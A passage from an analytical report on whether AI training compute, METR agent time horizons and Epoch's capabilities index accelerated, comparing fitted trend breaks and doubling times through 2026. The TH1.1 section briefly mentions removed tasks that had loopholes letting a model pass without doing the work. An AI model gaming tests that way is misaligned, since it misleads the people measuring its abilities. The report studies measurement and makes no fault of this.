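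Removing the large-scale models reduces the drop to a factor of five. Training compute for the regular-scale models also doubled faster within each half of the period (every 4.5 and 4.2 months) than over the whole period. The intervals for these estimates are wide (3.2 to 7.8 months for the first half), so noise in the short windows may explain the remaining drop. The safest explanation of the 3.4-month doubling time is that it came from a five-year window that ended with two exceptional models.

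Extrapolating the 3.4-month doubling time would have greatly overestimated later training compute. AlphaGo Zero used about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP by OpenAI's estimates. Doubling that every 3.4 months gives 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP by December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra, then one of the two largest models with a compute estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini Ultra used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times less.

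### Formal model comparisons in 2023 and 2024

Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, made one of the first formal comparisons between a straight trend line and a kinked one, using models trained with at least 10% as much compute as the previous record-holder. The kinked line, in which growth slows, had a BIC 32 points lower. Lohn read this as a sign that diminishing returns were discouraging ever-larger models, and thought it unlikely that anyone could return to the trend of the 2010s.

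In May 2024, Epoch AI, which now maintains the dataset, repeated the analysis with 333 compute estimates since 2010, up from 98 in the 2022 paper. It dropped the Z-score rule and defined frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute at release, a definition less sensitive to outliers. It compared a single exponential trend with two kinds of trend that have one break, choosing the break date with the lowest BIC and requiring at least ten models on each side. It also tested hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises smoothly. The BIC scores are below.

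| Fitted trend | All notable models | Top 10 | Top 10 without AlphaGo Master and Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exponential | 1,351.9 | 239.3 | 222.4 |
| One break, joined lines | 1,358.1 | 201.4 | 201.5 |
| One break, separate lines | 1,361.3 | 195.1 | 203.2 |
| Hyperbolic growth | 1,354.5 | 276.1 | 261.6 |

For notable models in general, a single exponential describes the growth in training compute best, at 4.1x a year (90% interval 3.7x to 4.6x), or a doubling every 5.9 months. The earlier estimate of a six-month doubling time therefore held up with three times as much data. Epoch AI did not rule out an acceleration, though, because the preferred trend model changed between bootstrap samples.

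Compute growth did slow among the top ten models. A single line fitted to the data since 2010 gives growth of 5.3x a year. Without the two Go systems, two joined lines fit best, with a bend in January 2018 (bootstrap interval October 2016 to August 2019) and growth of 4.2x a year afterwards (3.6x to 4.9x). Their BIC advantage of 21 points holds up under the heavier penalty of 2 ln n for searching for the break date. The evidence for the break is probably still overstated, because an ordinary bootstrap treats models as independent, while the largest models come from a few companies that build on their own earlier work.

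The growth rate after the break is less certain than the break itself. With the Go systems included, recent growth is 3.3x a year (doubling every 7.0 months) if the trend lines must meet at the break, and 4.4x a year (doubling every 5.7 months) if they need not. Epoch AI recommended summarizing recent growth as 4–5x a year. It suggested that developers in the early 2010s had been catching up with hardware they already had, and that runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build, though it was not confident in this explanation.

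Varying the size of the frontier group from the top 5 to the top 20 made little difference. The single-line slope stayed between 5.15x and 5.44x, and the fit with a break outperformed the single line in every bootstrap sample.

Training compute for notable language models has grown 9.5x a year since June 2017, against 4.1x a year since 2010 for notable models in general, because language models started smaller. Among the ten largest language models, Epoch AI found that growth slowed to about 5.0x a year (3.1x to 7.3x) around mid-2020, near the release of GPT-3. Growth slowed because language models had caught up with the largest models in other fields, and anyone who extended the earlier rate would have greatly overestimated the training compute of later models.

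Epoch AI did not accept every break that improved the BIC. For Google DeepMind's top models, a fit with separate lines scored 34 BIC points better than a single line. But the single line had smaller errors in cross-validation, which fits the trend to part of the data and tests it on the rest, so Epoch AI kept the single line.

It also checked the growth rate against later models. GPT-3 used 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. At 4x a year, the largest model would reach about 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023 and 4 × 10²⁵ by December. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released that March, used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that Gemini Ultra, released that December, used 5 × 10²⁵. The large-scale trend from the 2022 paper was much too low. Extended to December 2023, it gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of the estimate for Gemini Ultra. That trend describes a typical large-scale model rather than the largest one, but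 this explains only part of the gap.

### The estimates of 2025 and 2026

Recent estimates are close to those of 2024. The September 2025 version of Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gave growth of 4.4x a year for notable models since 2010. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives 5x a year for frontier language models (the top five by compute) since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. An undated Epoch AI summary puts the 90% interval at 4x to 6x and lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Growth from GPT-3 would have reached 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by then at 4x a year, and 1.1 × 10²⁷ at 5x.

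| Claimed era or rate | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 20 months or so before about 2010 | Survives |
| Doubling every 3.4 months from 2012 | Abandoned |
| Doubling every 6 months or so since about 2010 | Survives for notable models |
| Separate large-scale trend from late 2015, doubling every 10 months | Dropped in favour of a top-5 or top-10 group |
| Slowdown at the frontier around 2018 | Supported by BIC, but its size depends on outliers and on joined or separate lines |

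Popular accounts have gone back to two eras. Giattino and Samborska's *Training computation of notable AI systems has doubled every 6 months* gives a doubling time of 21 months before about 2010 and six months after. Epoch AI still uses the term "large-scale", but now for any model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. This fixed threshold cannot define an era, because a growing number of ordinary models pass it every year.

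The best-performing models are also no longer always the ones trained with the most compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 was the first main GPT model to use less compute than its predecessor. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training, the stage after initial training on text, and could get better results from a smaller model. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute. A threefold rise over that period would be a doubling every 19 months, close to the pace before deep learning, while the training compute of the largest models grew 5x a year. Whether compute growth slowed after 2023 therefore depends on whether "frontier" means the models with the most compute or those with the best performance. Epoch AI expected this gap to be temporary, since post-training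 would soon take up a large share of total compute.

Compute growth may slow further. Training runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year, which accounts for roughly a third of compute growth. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense, and expects frontier models to reach that limit around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). If nothing replaced that source of growth, compute growth would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x, a doubling every 6.5 months. Because Epoch AI predicted this date in advance, an analyst could later test for a break there without correcting for a search over possible dates.

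### What a formal multiple-break analysis would have to settle

None of these studies applied the Bai–Perron procedure, described earlier, to the whole record from the 1950s to the present. Epoch AI's 2024 comparison allowed only one break and started in 2010, so it could not test for the largest change in the series. Anyone doing the full analysis would first have to make several choices that the procedure does not determine.

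The dates of the eras depend partly on which models are included in the series. Trends fitted to all notable models have shown no break since 2010, while the top ten models have shown a slowdown around 2018 and the top ten language models a slowdown around 2020. The rule for notable models now depends partly on compute, because Epoch AI includes models that cost more than $1 million to train even if few people cite them. Changing such a rule can change the slope even if developers behave the same way.

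The analyst would also have to decide whether the data show one trend that breaks or two groups of models with separate trends. The Bai–Perron method assumes a single line at any given time. If two lines run side by side, it may place a break where the second group appears, or where that group's share of the sample changes. A fairer test would fit a mixture, in which each model after 2015 has some probability of belonging to either line, and compare it with a single line that has one or two breaks. The analyst would need to set a rule beforehand for handling the two Go systems, since leaving them out changes both the preferred type of break and the recent growth rate.

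When data are spread unevenly over time, a minimum segment length can exclude plausible break dates. The 2022 fits used 117 models, and the usual 15% trimming excludes the 18 at each end as break points. Only 19 models are older than 2010, so the search could place a break at most one model before 2010, even though the fitted lines cross in 2008 or 2009. Lighter trimming would solve this but would also raise the threshold for detecting a break.

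The noise in the compute estimates also varies by era. The older estimates may be off by a factor of ten, and the newest are also uncertain because companies disclose less. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ninefold span that equals more than 16 months of growth at the current rate. It labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4 "speculative". The analyst should therefore allow a different error variance in each era and resample the uncertain estimates, as in the checklist above.

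Finally, the acceleration around 2010 may have been gradual rather than sudden, which Epoch AI notes is compatible with the longer history. Epoch's hyperbolic curve did poorly on the top ten models, but Epoch tested it only on data since 2010, after most of the acceleration had happened. Testing for a gradual change requires older models, and there are few from the years just before 2010, when gradual and sudden changes would look most different.

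## Whether agent task-length doubling sped up in 2024 and 2025

The time-horizon series is much shorter than the compute series. By the end of 2025, METR had measured 17 record-setting models, 12 of them released since May 2024. Claims that the recent trend is faster date back to the series' first publication.

### A faster trend in six models

Kwa and colleagues noticed a possible speed-up before they had a long-run trend to compare it with. Their first, exploratory fit covered nine models from 2023 and 2024 and used only tasks of a minute or more. Time horizons doubled about every six months across all nine models, but about every three months among the 2024 models. Only two of the nine were from 2023, so they judged that extrapolating from these data would not be robust. They then wrote 66 very short tasks, which let them score GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and extend the series back to 2019.

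The longer series gave a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval from 171 to 249. The doubling time was 213 days when the required success rate was 80% instead of 50%. Models from 2024 alone gave 104 days, and OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were above the long-run line. Kwa and colleagues called the difference between the two trends "difficult to distinguish from noise", although it persisted when they changed the method, for example by using continuous scores instead of pass or fail. The faster trend was based on six record-setting models, from GPT-4o in May 2024 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025.

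Measured time horizons doubled even faster, about every 70 days, on SWE-bench Verified, a second benchmark made up of real issues from open-source software projects, but that trend is too steep because of errors in the human task times. Those times are estimates for an engineer who already knows the code, and for the easiest tasks they were too short compared with the times of METR's contractors. This error lowers the measured time horizons of the weakest models most.

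### Rates for single years

Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, written in August 2025 after GPT-5's release, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for expecting much faster progress, with time horizons reaching eight hours by that August, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 was probably somewhat faster than the historical rate "but not much faster", and that there had been no very large jumps.

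Greenblatt's doubling time of 185 days for 2024 is much longer than the 104 days that Kwa and colleagues found for models from the same year. The starting point can explain the whole difference. In TH1, the time horizon was 8.6 minutes for the GPT-4 version of November 2023, 9.2 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024, and 39 minutes for o1 in December 2024. The doubling time is 185 days from the GPT-4 version to o1, but 104 days from GPT-4o to o1. Starting with GPT-4o leaves out the previous six months, when the record hardly moved.

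The 2025 rate was also uncertain because, by August, it depended on five record-setting models released within six months. If each score has an error of half a doubling, as in the table on short segments above, the standard error of a slope through those five is about 1.4 doublings a year. That is larger than the difference between a 210-day and a 135-day doubling time, which is 1.0 doublings a year, so Greenblatt's caution was reasonable on the evidence then available.

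### The revision from TH1 to TH1.1

In January 2026, METR replaced TH1 with a larger suite, TH1.1. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, which raised the total from 170 to 228, and it changed the definition or the human time of 53 others. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Most of the tasks METR removed or changed had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. METR also moved its tests to new software.

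METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had scored on TH1. It left out the others because they were no longer available, would have needed major changes to the tools they worked with, or had been too far behind the frontier at release to affect the trend. The doubling times, in days, changed as follows, with 95% intervals where METR gives them.

| Models included | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
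| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid under TH1.1. The 20% figure is roughly the fall in the doubling time, while the growth rate, in doublings per year, rose by 26%.

The trend became steeper because the older models' scores fell and the newer ones' rose.

| Model | TH1 (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Change in doublings |
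|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −0.6 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 56 | 60 | +0.1 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 94 | 121 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 | 214 | +0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 | 320 | +0.1 |

Between the second GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled every 147 days on TH1 and every 116 days on TH1.1. The two estimates use the same models and dates and differ only in the tasks and testing software.

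The full-period figure stayed at 196 days because METR did not re-estimate GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, but combined their old scores with the new ones for later models. The oldest models have the most influence on the slope. GPT-4 is fairly close to the average date of the series, so lowering its March 2023 score by one doubling raises the slope of the full TH1 series by less than 1%. The same change raises the slope of the series since 2023 by about 10%. METR noticed that the full series now fitted a straight line slightly less well, as one would expect if the revision sharpened a bend.

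The new testing software explains little of the change. METR ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and the new software, and each model's time horizon differed by at most three minutes between the two. METR tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 with the old software before that model was withdrawn, so the fall in its score must come from the tasks or from chance variation between runs.

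METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so measure a slightly different trend, because it enlarged the suite without rigid selection criteria. The new doubling time since 2023 is inside the old interval, but this is only weakly reassuring because the interval describes how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and most TH1.1 tasks were already in TH1.

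METR's intervals also leave out the possibility that developers happened to release a few unusually strong models in 2025, because METR does not resample the models.

### Searches for the break

Fitting a trend from 2023 or 2024 onward does not show when growth changed, so several analysts have searched for the date. One analyst on the forum LessWrong fitted a straight line and a two-segment line to METR's record-setters, and the two-segment line had the lower BIC. The analyst then repeated the search a few thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models. The median break was at 2024.31, or late April 2024. Half of the dates fell between 2024.14 and 2024.35, but the 5th percentile was 2023.00 and the 95th was 2024.36.

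These percentiles probably understate the uncertainty. Each sample keeps 80% of the original data, so for ordinary estimates the spread across samples is only about half the true standard error. The exercise also holds each model's score fixed, which leaves out any error in the scores themselves.

A second LessWrong analysis, which used the AIC instead of the BIC, found breaks in March 2024 for the 50% time horizon and April 2024 for the 80% one. A quadratic curve fit the data much better than a straight line, and two segments fit better still.

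Epoch AI fitted joined lines to METR's TH1 data up to November 2025 and found that growth in time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024, six months after the break in Epoch AI's own capabilities index. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI later compared eight kinds of curve on TH1.1 data and found strong evidence of a speed-up relative to a single trend since 2023. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit best, but several accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI did not settle on a growth rate.

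### Why the dates and sizes differ

Much of the disagreement between April and October 2024 probably comes from how the analysts dated a few old models. METR dates a model to its developer's first public announcement. In the table Epoch AI published with its analysis, some models instead have the date of the particular version METR tested.

- METR puts GPT-2 in early 2019, when OpenAI announced it. Epoch AI's table puts it in November 2019.
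- GPT-3.5 came out in March 2022, but the version in the table is from September 2023. GPT-4 had a higher score by then, so GPT-3.5 no longer counts as a record-setter.
- OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024, but the version in the table is from November 2024. It too drops out of the record.

The effect is easy to check by fitting joined lines to the same TH1 scores under both sets of dates.

| | First announcement | Tested version |
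|---|---|---|
| Record-setting models | 17 | 15 |
| Doubling time on a single line | 196 days | 187 days |
| Best break date | May 2024 | October 2024 |
| Doubling time before the break | 7.4 months | 6.6 months |
| Doubling time after the break | 4.4 months | 4.6 months |
| Speed-up | 67% | 43% |
| Approximate 95% range for the date | July 2023 to December 2024 | January 2024 to June 2025 |

The first column reproduces METR's 196 days, and its dates are close to the LessWrong dates. The second column reproduces Epoch AI's date and, within rounding, its 40%. The results are compatible because both date ranges include all of 2024.

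GPT-4o largely determines the earlier date. It lies more than one doubling below a single line through all 17 models, so a bent line fits best if it stays low until GPT-4o and then turns upwards. OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, or 2024.36, which is also the 95th percentile in the first LessWrong analysis. Without GPT-4o, the line no longer needs to stay low until May, so the best-fitting break can come later.

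The estimates of the speed-up differ mainly because the old trend differs, while the doubling time after the break hardly changes. Moving GPT-2 nine months later and leaving out GPT-3.5 makes early growth look faster, so the same recent growth is a smaller speed-up. METR's doubling time of 109 days for TH1 models since 2024 is shorter than either estimate, but an ordinary line through the twelve record-setters from GPT-4o onwards gives 132 days. METR may have chosen or weighted the models differently.

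The choice of dates also affects how strong the evidence looks. The F statistic for adding a bend to the trend is about 21 with announcement dates and about 10 with version dates. A cautious threshold that accounts for searching for the break date is between 11 and 12, so the bend passes with announcement dates and just misses with version dates. Removing Claude Opus 4.5, the newest and highest point, lowers the F statistics at the same break dates to about 15 and 6. All these figures rest on the assumption that the models' deviations from the trend are independent, which probably makes a break look more certain than it is.

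Announcement dates are better here because a forecaster wants to know when a capability first became available, and a version from September 2023 is a poor guide to when OpenAI reached the level of GPT-3.5. This objection is weaker for GPT-2, because OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but did not release the full-sized version, which METR tested, until November.

### A break or a smooth acceleration

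Growth might also have sped up gradually since 2019. The next table compares BIC for three fits to the TH1 record-setters, with the break date counted as one parameter. A lower BIC is better, and scores are comparable only within a column.

| Fit | First announcement | Tested version |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | −14.5 | −24.2 |
| Smooth quadratic curve | −25.2 | −24.2 |
| Two joined lines | −24.2 | −28.1 |

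With announcement dates, the smooth curve and the broken line are almost tied, and both are far better than a single straight line. With version dates, the broken line is best and the smooth curve is no better than a straight line, so the dates chosen for three old models change the result. The second LessWrong analysis found two segments better than a quadratic, but it used the AIC, which penalizes a searched break date less.

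METR still describes the trend as exponential and reports on its measurement page that an exponential curve fits much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. That comparison used models up to March 2025, when only six record-setting models from the faster period existed. It rules out some kinds of extreme acceleration before then but provides little evidence about what happened afterwards.

The quadratic and the broken line give similar descriptions of 2025. With announcement dates, the quadratic's doubling time falls steadily from about twelve months in early 2019 to 4.6 months in November 2025, while the broken line's is 4.4 months throughout the period after the break. The two shapes differ more in the explanations they support. A sharp break in 2024 suggests that something specific happened around then, such as the arrival of reasoning models, while a gradual acceleration requires a cause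 that had been present for years.

Part of the apparent break may be a slow period followed by a recovery. On TH1.1, the record rose from 3.5 minutes in March 2023 to about 5 minutes with GPT-4o in May 2024, half a doubling in 14 months. It then doubled six times in the 18 months to Claude Opus 4.5. If GPT-4o was below trend, some of that later growth was catching up, but this would explain growth only until the record returned to the old trend. In the TH1 data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lies almost exactly on the single line with a 196-day doubling time, and every later record-setter lies above it. By November 2025, the later segment of the broken line was about three times as high as an extension of the earlier one.

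### METR's November 2026 update

The most useful new evidence comes from another year of model releases. Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months across TH1.1 and TH2. They also found that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed harder tasks because estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on TH1.1, as it has warned on its measurement page since May 2026.

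The 27-hour result is a rough test of the fits above, which use no model released after November 2025. The fits give the following time horizons when extended to the day of the update.

| Fit to TH1 models up to November 2025 | Time horizon on 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| One straight line | 9 hours |
| Smooth quadratic curve | 22 hours |
| Two joined lines | 24 hours |

These fits use announcement dates. The 27-hour result is above the single line's 95% prediction interval of about 3 to 23 hours. The model must have come out before the update, when the old line was slightly lower, so using its real release date would widen the gap. A one-off run of strong models in 2025 would not by itself have kept the record this far above the old line for another year.

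The test is inexact because TH1 and TH2 contain different tasks. GPT-5's time horizon was 55% higher on TH1.1 than on TH1, and an equally large difference between TH1 and TH2 would put 27 hours back inside the single line's interval. The slope is better evidence because a constant proportional difference between the suites does not affect growth within either one. However, a jump at the changeover could still distort a trend that combines the suites.

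The highest score also suggests somewhat slower growth than the 3.6-month doubling time. Going from one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 27 hours on the day of the update means doubling every 4.4 months. The true doubling time is shorter if the 27-hour model came out well before the update, and a difference in difficulty between the suites could explain the rest of the gap. The evidence for a lasting change holds with either figure, because both are much shorter than seven months.

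Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, gives four months as the doubling time in METR's original plot, but the original paper found seven months. Four months is close to METR's January 2026 estimate for models since 2023, so a reader who takes it as the original rate would conclude that the doubling time had barely changed.

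A single trend with a seven-month doubling time from 2019 to 2026 is now hard to defend. The doubling time probably began to fall between mid-2023 and the end of 2024, and had probably reached four to five months by 2025. The record does not show whether the growth rate changed suddenly or over several years.

### Remaining doubts about the measurements

Few of the tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times. TH1 had 6 and the larger TH1.1 has 5, so the times for almost all the added long tasks are estimates. If METR overestimated how long these tasks take people, the newest models would look too strong and the trend too steep.

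The shortage of measured times for long tasks is unlikely to have created the bend in the 2024–2025 data. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only record-setting model before 2026 with a TH1 time horizon above three hours, so the estimates for most models in those fits depended mainly on shorter tasks. The error would also have to be large to explain the bend, because the later trend ended at three times the level of the earlier trend extended to the same date. The 2026 estimates are more vulnerable to this error because time horizons are now in the range where METR has few measured times.

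METR's task lengths also leave out failed human attempts. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for them raises time horizons by 28% to 47%, and that including uncertainty in the human times widens the horizons' intervals by 14%. These corrections changed the doubling time by less than 10%, far less than the 30% to 40% fall that the joined fits above imply.

Nguyen and Fithian raise a different concern. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. The record time horizon rose through most of that range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, around the time of the supposed break. A small gain in ability could therefore have produced a large gain in time horizon then. In Nguyen and Fithian's preferred model, some estimates for GPT-4-era systems fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

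However, Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly from its successes and failures, without converting ability into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's time horizons on the log scale with an R² of 0.996. They left 0.4% of the variation unexplained, while the bend accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the TH1 data, so most of the bend is probably also present in the models' success rates. This does not address Lewis's objection that equal steps on such a scale may not be equal steps in capability.

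Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising steadily with human time beyond the roughly 30-hour limit of the range they studied. If TH2 contains another stretch of longer tasks that are about equally hard for AI systems, time horizons could rise quickly through it and create a second apparent speed-up.

METR does not measure every notable model, and in mid-2026 its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without an estimate. If an unmeasured model would have set a record, the next measured model appears to make a larger jump than it did. On 3 March 2026, METR also corrected a curve-fitting error that had affected its measurements, so analyses using data downloaded before then may not match later ones.

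The speed-up applies to tasks that a program can score. The November update also included tasks that require judgement, on which models did worse. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results describe performance in late 2026, and without comparable scores for models from before 2024, they cannot show whether progress on such tasks sped up too.

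## Whether other measures of AI capability show the same break

If the speed-up in time horizons reflects a real change in AI progress, it should also appear in measures built from other tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the broadest of these, combines dozens of benchmarks. Epoch AI found that the best available ECI score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024.

### The bend in the capabilities index

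The analysis covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The standard index starts in 2023, so Epoch AI relaxed its rules to include older models with as few as three benchmark scores. Seventeen models set a record at release. Epoch AI fitted two connected lines to those 17 scores and tried 5,000 dates for where they meet, excluding the earliest and latest tenth of the range.

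| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the break (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Growth after the break (points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The statistical case for the break is weaker than the slope ratio suggests. The BIC falls from 50.4 for a single line to 47.0 for two joined lines, which Epoch AI converts to odds of 5.7 to 1 in favour of a break. Epoch AI counts four parameters for the joined lines, which already includes the break date once. The heavier penalty for a searched date, described earlier, adds another ln 17, or about 2.8. This reduces the BIC difference to 0.6 and the odds to about 1.4 to 1. The heavier penalty is probably too large for joined lines, so fair odds lie somewhere between 1.4 to 1 and 5.7 to 1.

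Other checks give similar results. The BIC values imply an F statistic of about 10, just below the cautious threshold of 11 to 12 used for the time-horizon fits. When Epoch AI resampled the frontier scores 2,000 times, the joined lines had the lower BIC in about 80% of the samples.

Epoch AI did not compare the bent line with a smooth curve in this analysis, but the comparison is easy to make with its published scores. The table gives the BIC for all 17 record-setters and for the 13 from GPT-4 onwards, with the joint kept at 8 April 2024. BIC values are comparable only within a column.

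| Fit | All 17 models | 13 models from GPT-4 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 50.4 | 35.4 |
| Smooth quadratic curve | 48.6 | 28.4 |
| Two joined lines, date counted once | 47.0 | 20.9 |
| Two joined lines, heavier penalty for the date | 49.8 | 23.4 |

With all 17 models, the data barely distinguish a break from gradual acceleration or even steady growth. Without the four oldest models, the evidence for a break looks overwhelming, with growth of about 3 points a year before April 2024 and 16 points a year afterwards.

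The oldest models weaken the case for a break because their scores rise so steeply. The record went from 104.0 with Gopher in December 2021 to 118.6 with GPT-3.5 in March 2022, a gain of nearly 15 points in 97 days. These scores are also the least certain, with intervals of 82 to 110 for Gopher and 104 to 122 for GPT-3.5.

But starting the series with GPT-4 almost guarantees a flat early slope, because GPT-4 was far ahead of its competitors. No model beat it for 352 days, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called a record run, and Claude 3 Opus then passed it by less than a point. Only two models in the series come before the joint. Epoch AI reports that leaving out the older data does not substantially change its conclusions. The speed-up does appear with or without that data, but its size depends heavily on where the series starts.

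### Eight curves on four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a broader comparison that did include smooth curves, fitting eight curves to each of four measures. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and two of Epoch AI's own indices. One index combined results from several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath and questions in the style of a US mathematics competition. The other came from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

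| Curve | Formula for the score y at time t | Implied growth |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Can jump and change slope |
| Segmented line | Joined lines with at most one break | Can change slope once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Speeds up very gradually |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Speeds up steadily |
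| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Speeds up at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | a + b e^(ct) | Speeds up in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data, using the expanding window from the checklist above. The first window ended in January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI chose six-month prediction errors as its main criterion in advance.

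Using separate trends for reasoning models and other models performed best across the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. However, several accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure. Epoch AI's results are therefore strong evidence against constant growth since 2023 but much weaker evidence for a sudden break.

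The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight, because Epoch AI tested this grouping after it was clear that reasoning models scored well. Testing on later data reduces the danger of overfitting, but it does not correct for choosing the grouping after seeing the results, just as it would not correct for choosing a break date from the chart.

The exception was WeirdML, where a single straight line fit best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because developers have not focused their training on tasks like WeirdML's, which give models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. A lack of data is an equally plausible explanation, since WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, and even a sizeable change in slope might be undetectable with so few.

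### Were reasoning models the cause?

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the ECI break ends on 19 August 2024, more than three weeks before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Taken at face value, the interval rules out reasoning models as the cause of the break, although they are the most obvious explanation.

However, the interval comes from a fit with joined lines, which cannot represent a jump. If scores jump and then rise faster, a joined fit tends to put the bend before the jump so that the line can reach the higher scores. For example, in the trends that Epoch AI published in September 2026, the line for reasoning models is already 4.7 points above the line for other models on the day of o1-mini's release. Extended backward, the two lines meet in early February 2024, seven months before the release. An estimated bend in April is therefore compatible with a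 change in September 2024.

Developers released their first reasoning models at different times, which allows a better test. If reasoning caused the jump, each developer's scores should have jumped with that release. The ECI scores from September 2026 mostly fit this pattern.

| Developer | Best earlier model | First reasoning model | Weeks between them | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (August 2024), 129.1 | o1-mini (September 2024), 136.6 | 5 | 7.6 |
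| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024), 133.1 | R1 (January 2025), 139.7 | 4 | 6.6 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024), 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January 2025), 136.2 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), 134.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), 141.8 | 18 | 7.5 |

Three of the four developers gained about 7 points, roughly a year's progress at the old rate of 6 points a year. Google's first attempt gained little, but Gemini 2.5 Pro added 8.4 points ten weeks later. Individual scores are uncertain by several points, so the sizes of these gains are imprecise, but the pattern is still good evidence that reasoning training produced a level shift.

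It is harder to show that reasoning models also caused the steeper slope. Epoch AI's rate of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models includes the flat year after GPT-4. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-4.5 a year later, the non-reasoning frontier rose by about 11 points a year, not far below the 14 for reasoning models. The figure of 11 may be too high, because Claude 3 Opus is a low starting point, just as GPT-4 is a high one. Even so, some of the speed-up seems to have begun before reasoning models and continued in non-reasoning models.

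Epoch AI warns that the "reasoning model" label covers several changes that happened over the same few months. Developers began to use more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces what succeeds. They also used more computation to run models and trained them to write out their reasoning before answering. Reinforcement learning could have improved models that do not write out their reasoning, which might explain part of the faster growth among them. The September update cannot separate these effects, because it labels every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, and the reasoning and non-reasoning groups overlap for less than six months.

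In a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of short posts, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist argued that the 2024 break came from OpenAI, whose models began improving faster, overtook the others and so set the frontier. The slope of the trend for Anthropic's models did not rise in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggested that both breaks had the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later.

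The scores broadly support the first part of this account. Anthropic's best model gained about 11 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and about 14 a year from then until Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. This is a much smaller change than the near-doubling at the frontier. If nostalgebraist is right about the timing, the steeper slope came from the scale of reinforcement learning rather than from reasoning itself, because Anthropic had been selling a reasoning model since February 2025. The evidence is thin, with few models per company, and Anthropic's later break has other possible explanations.

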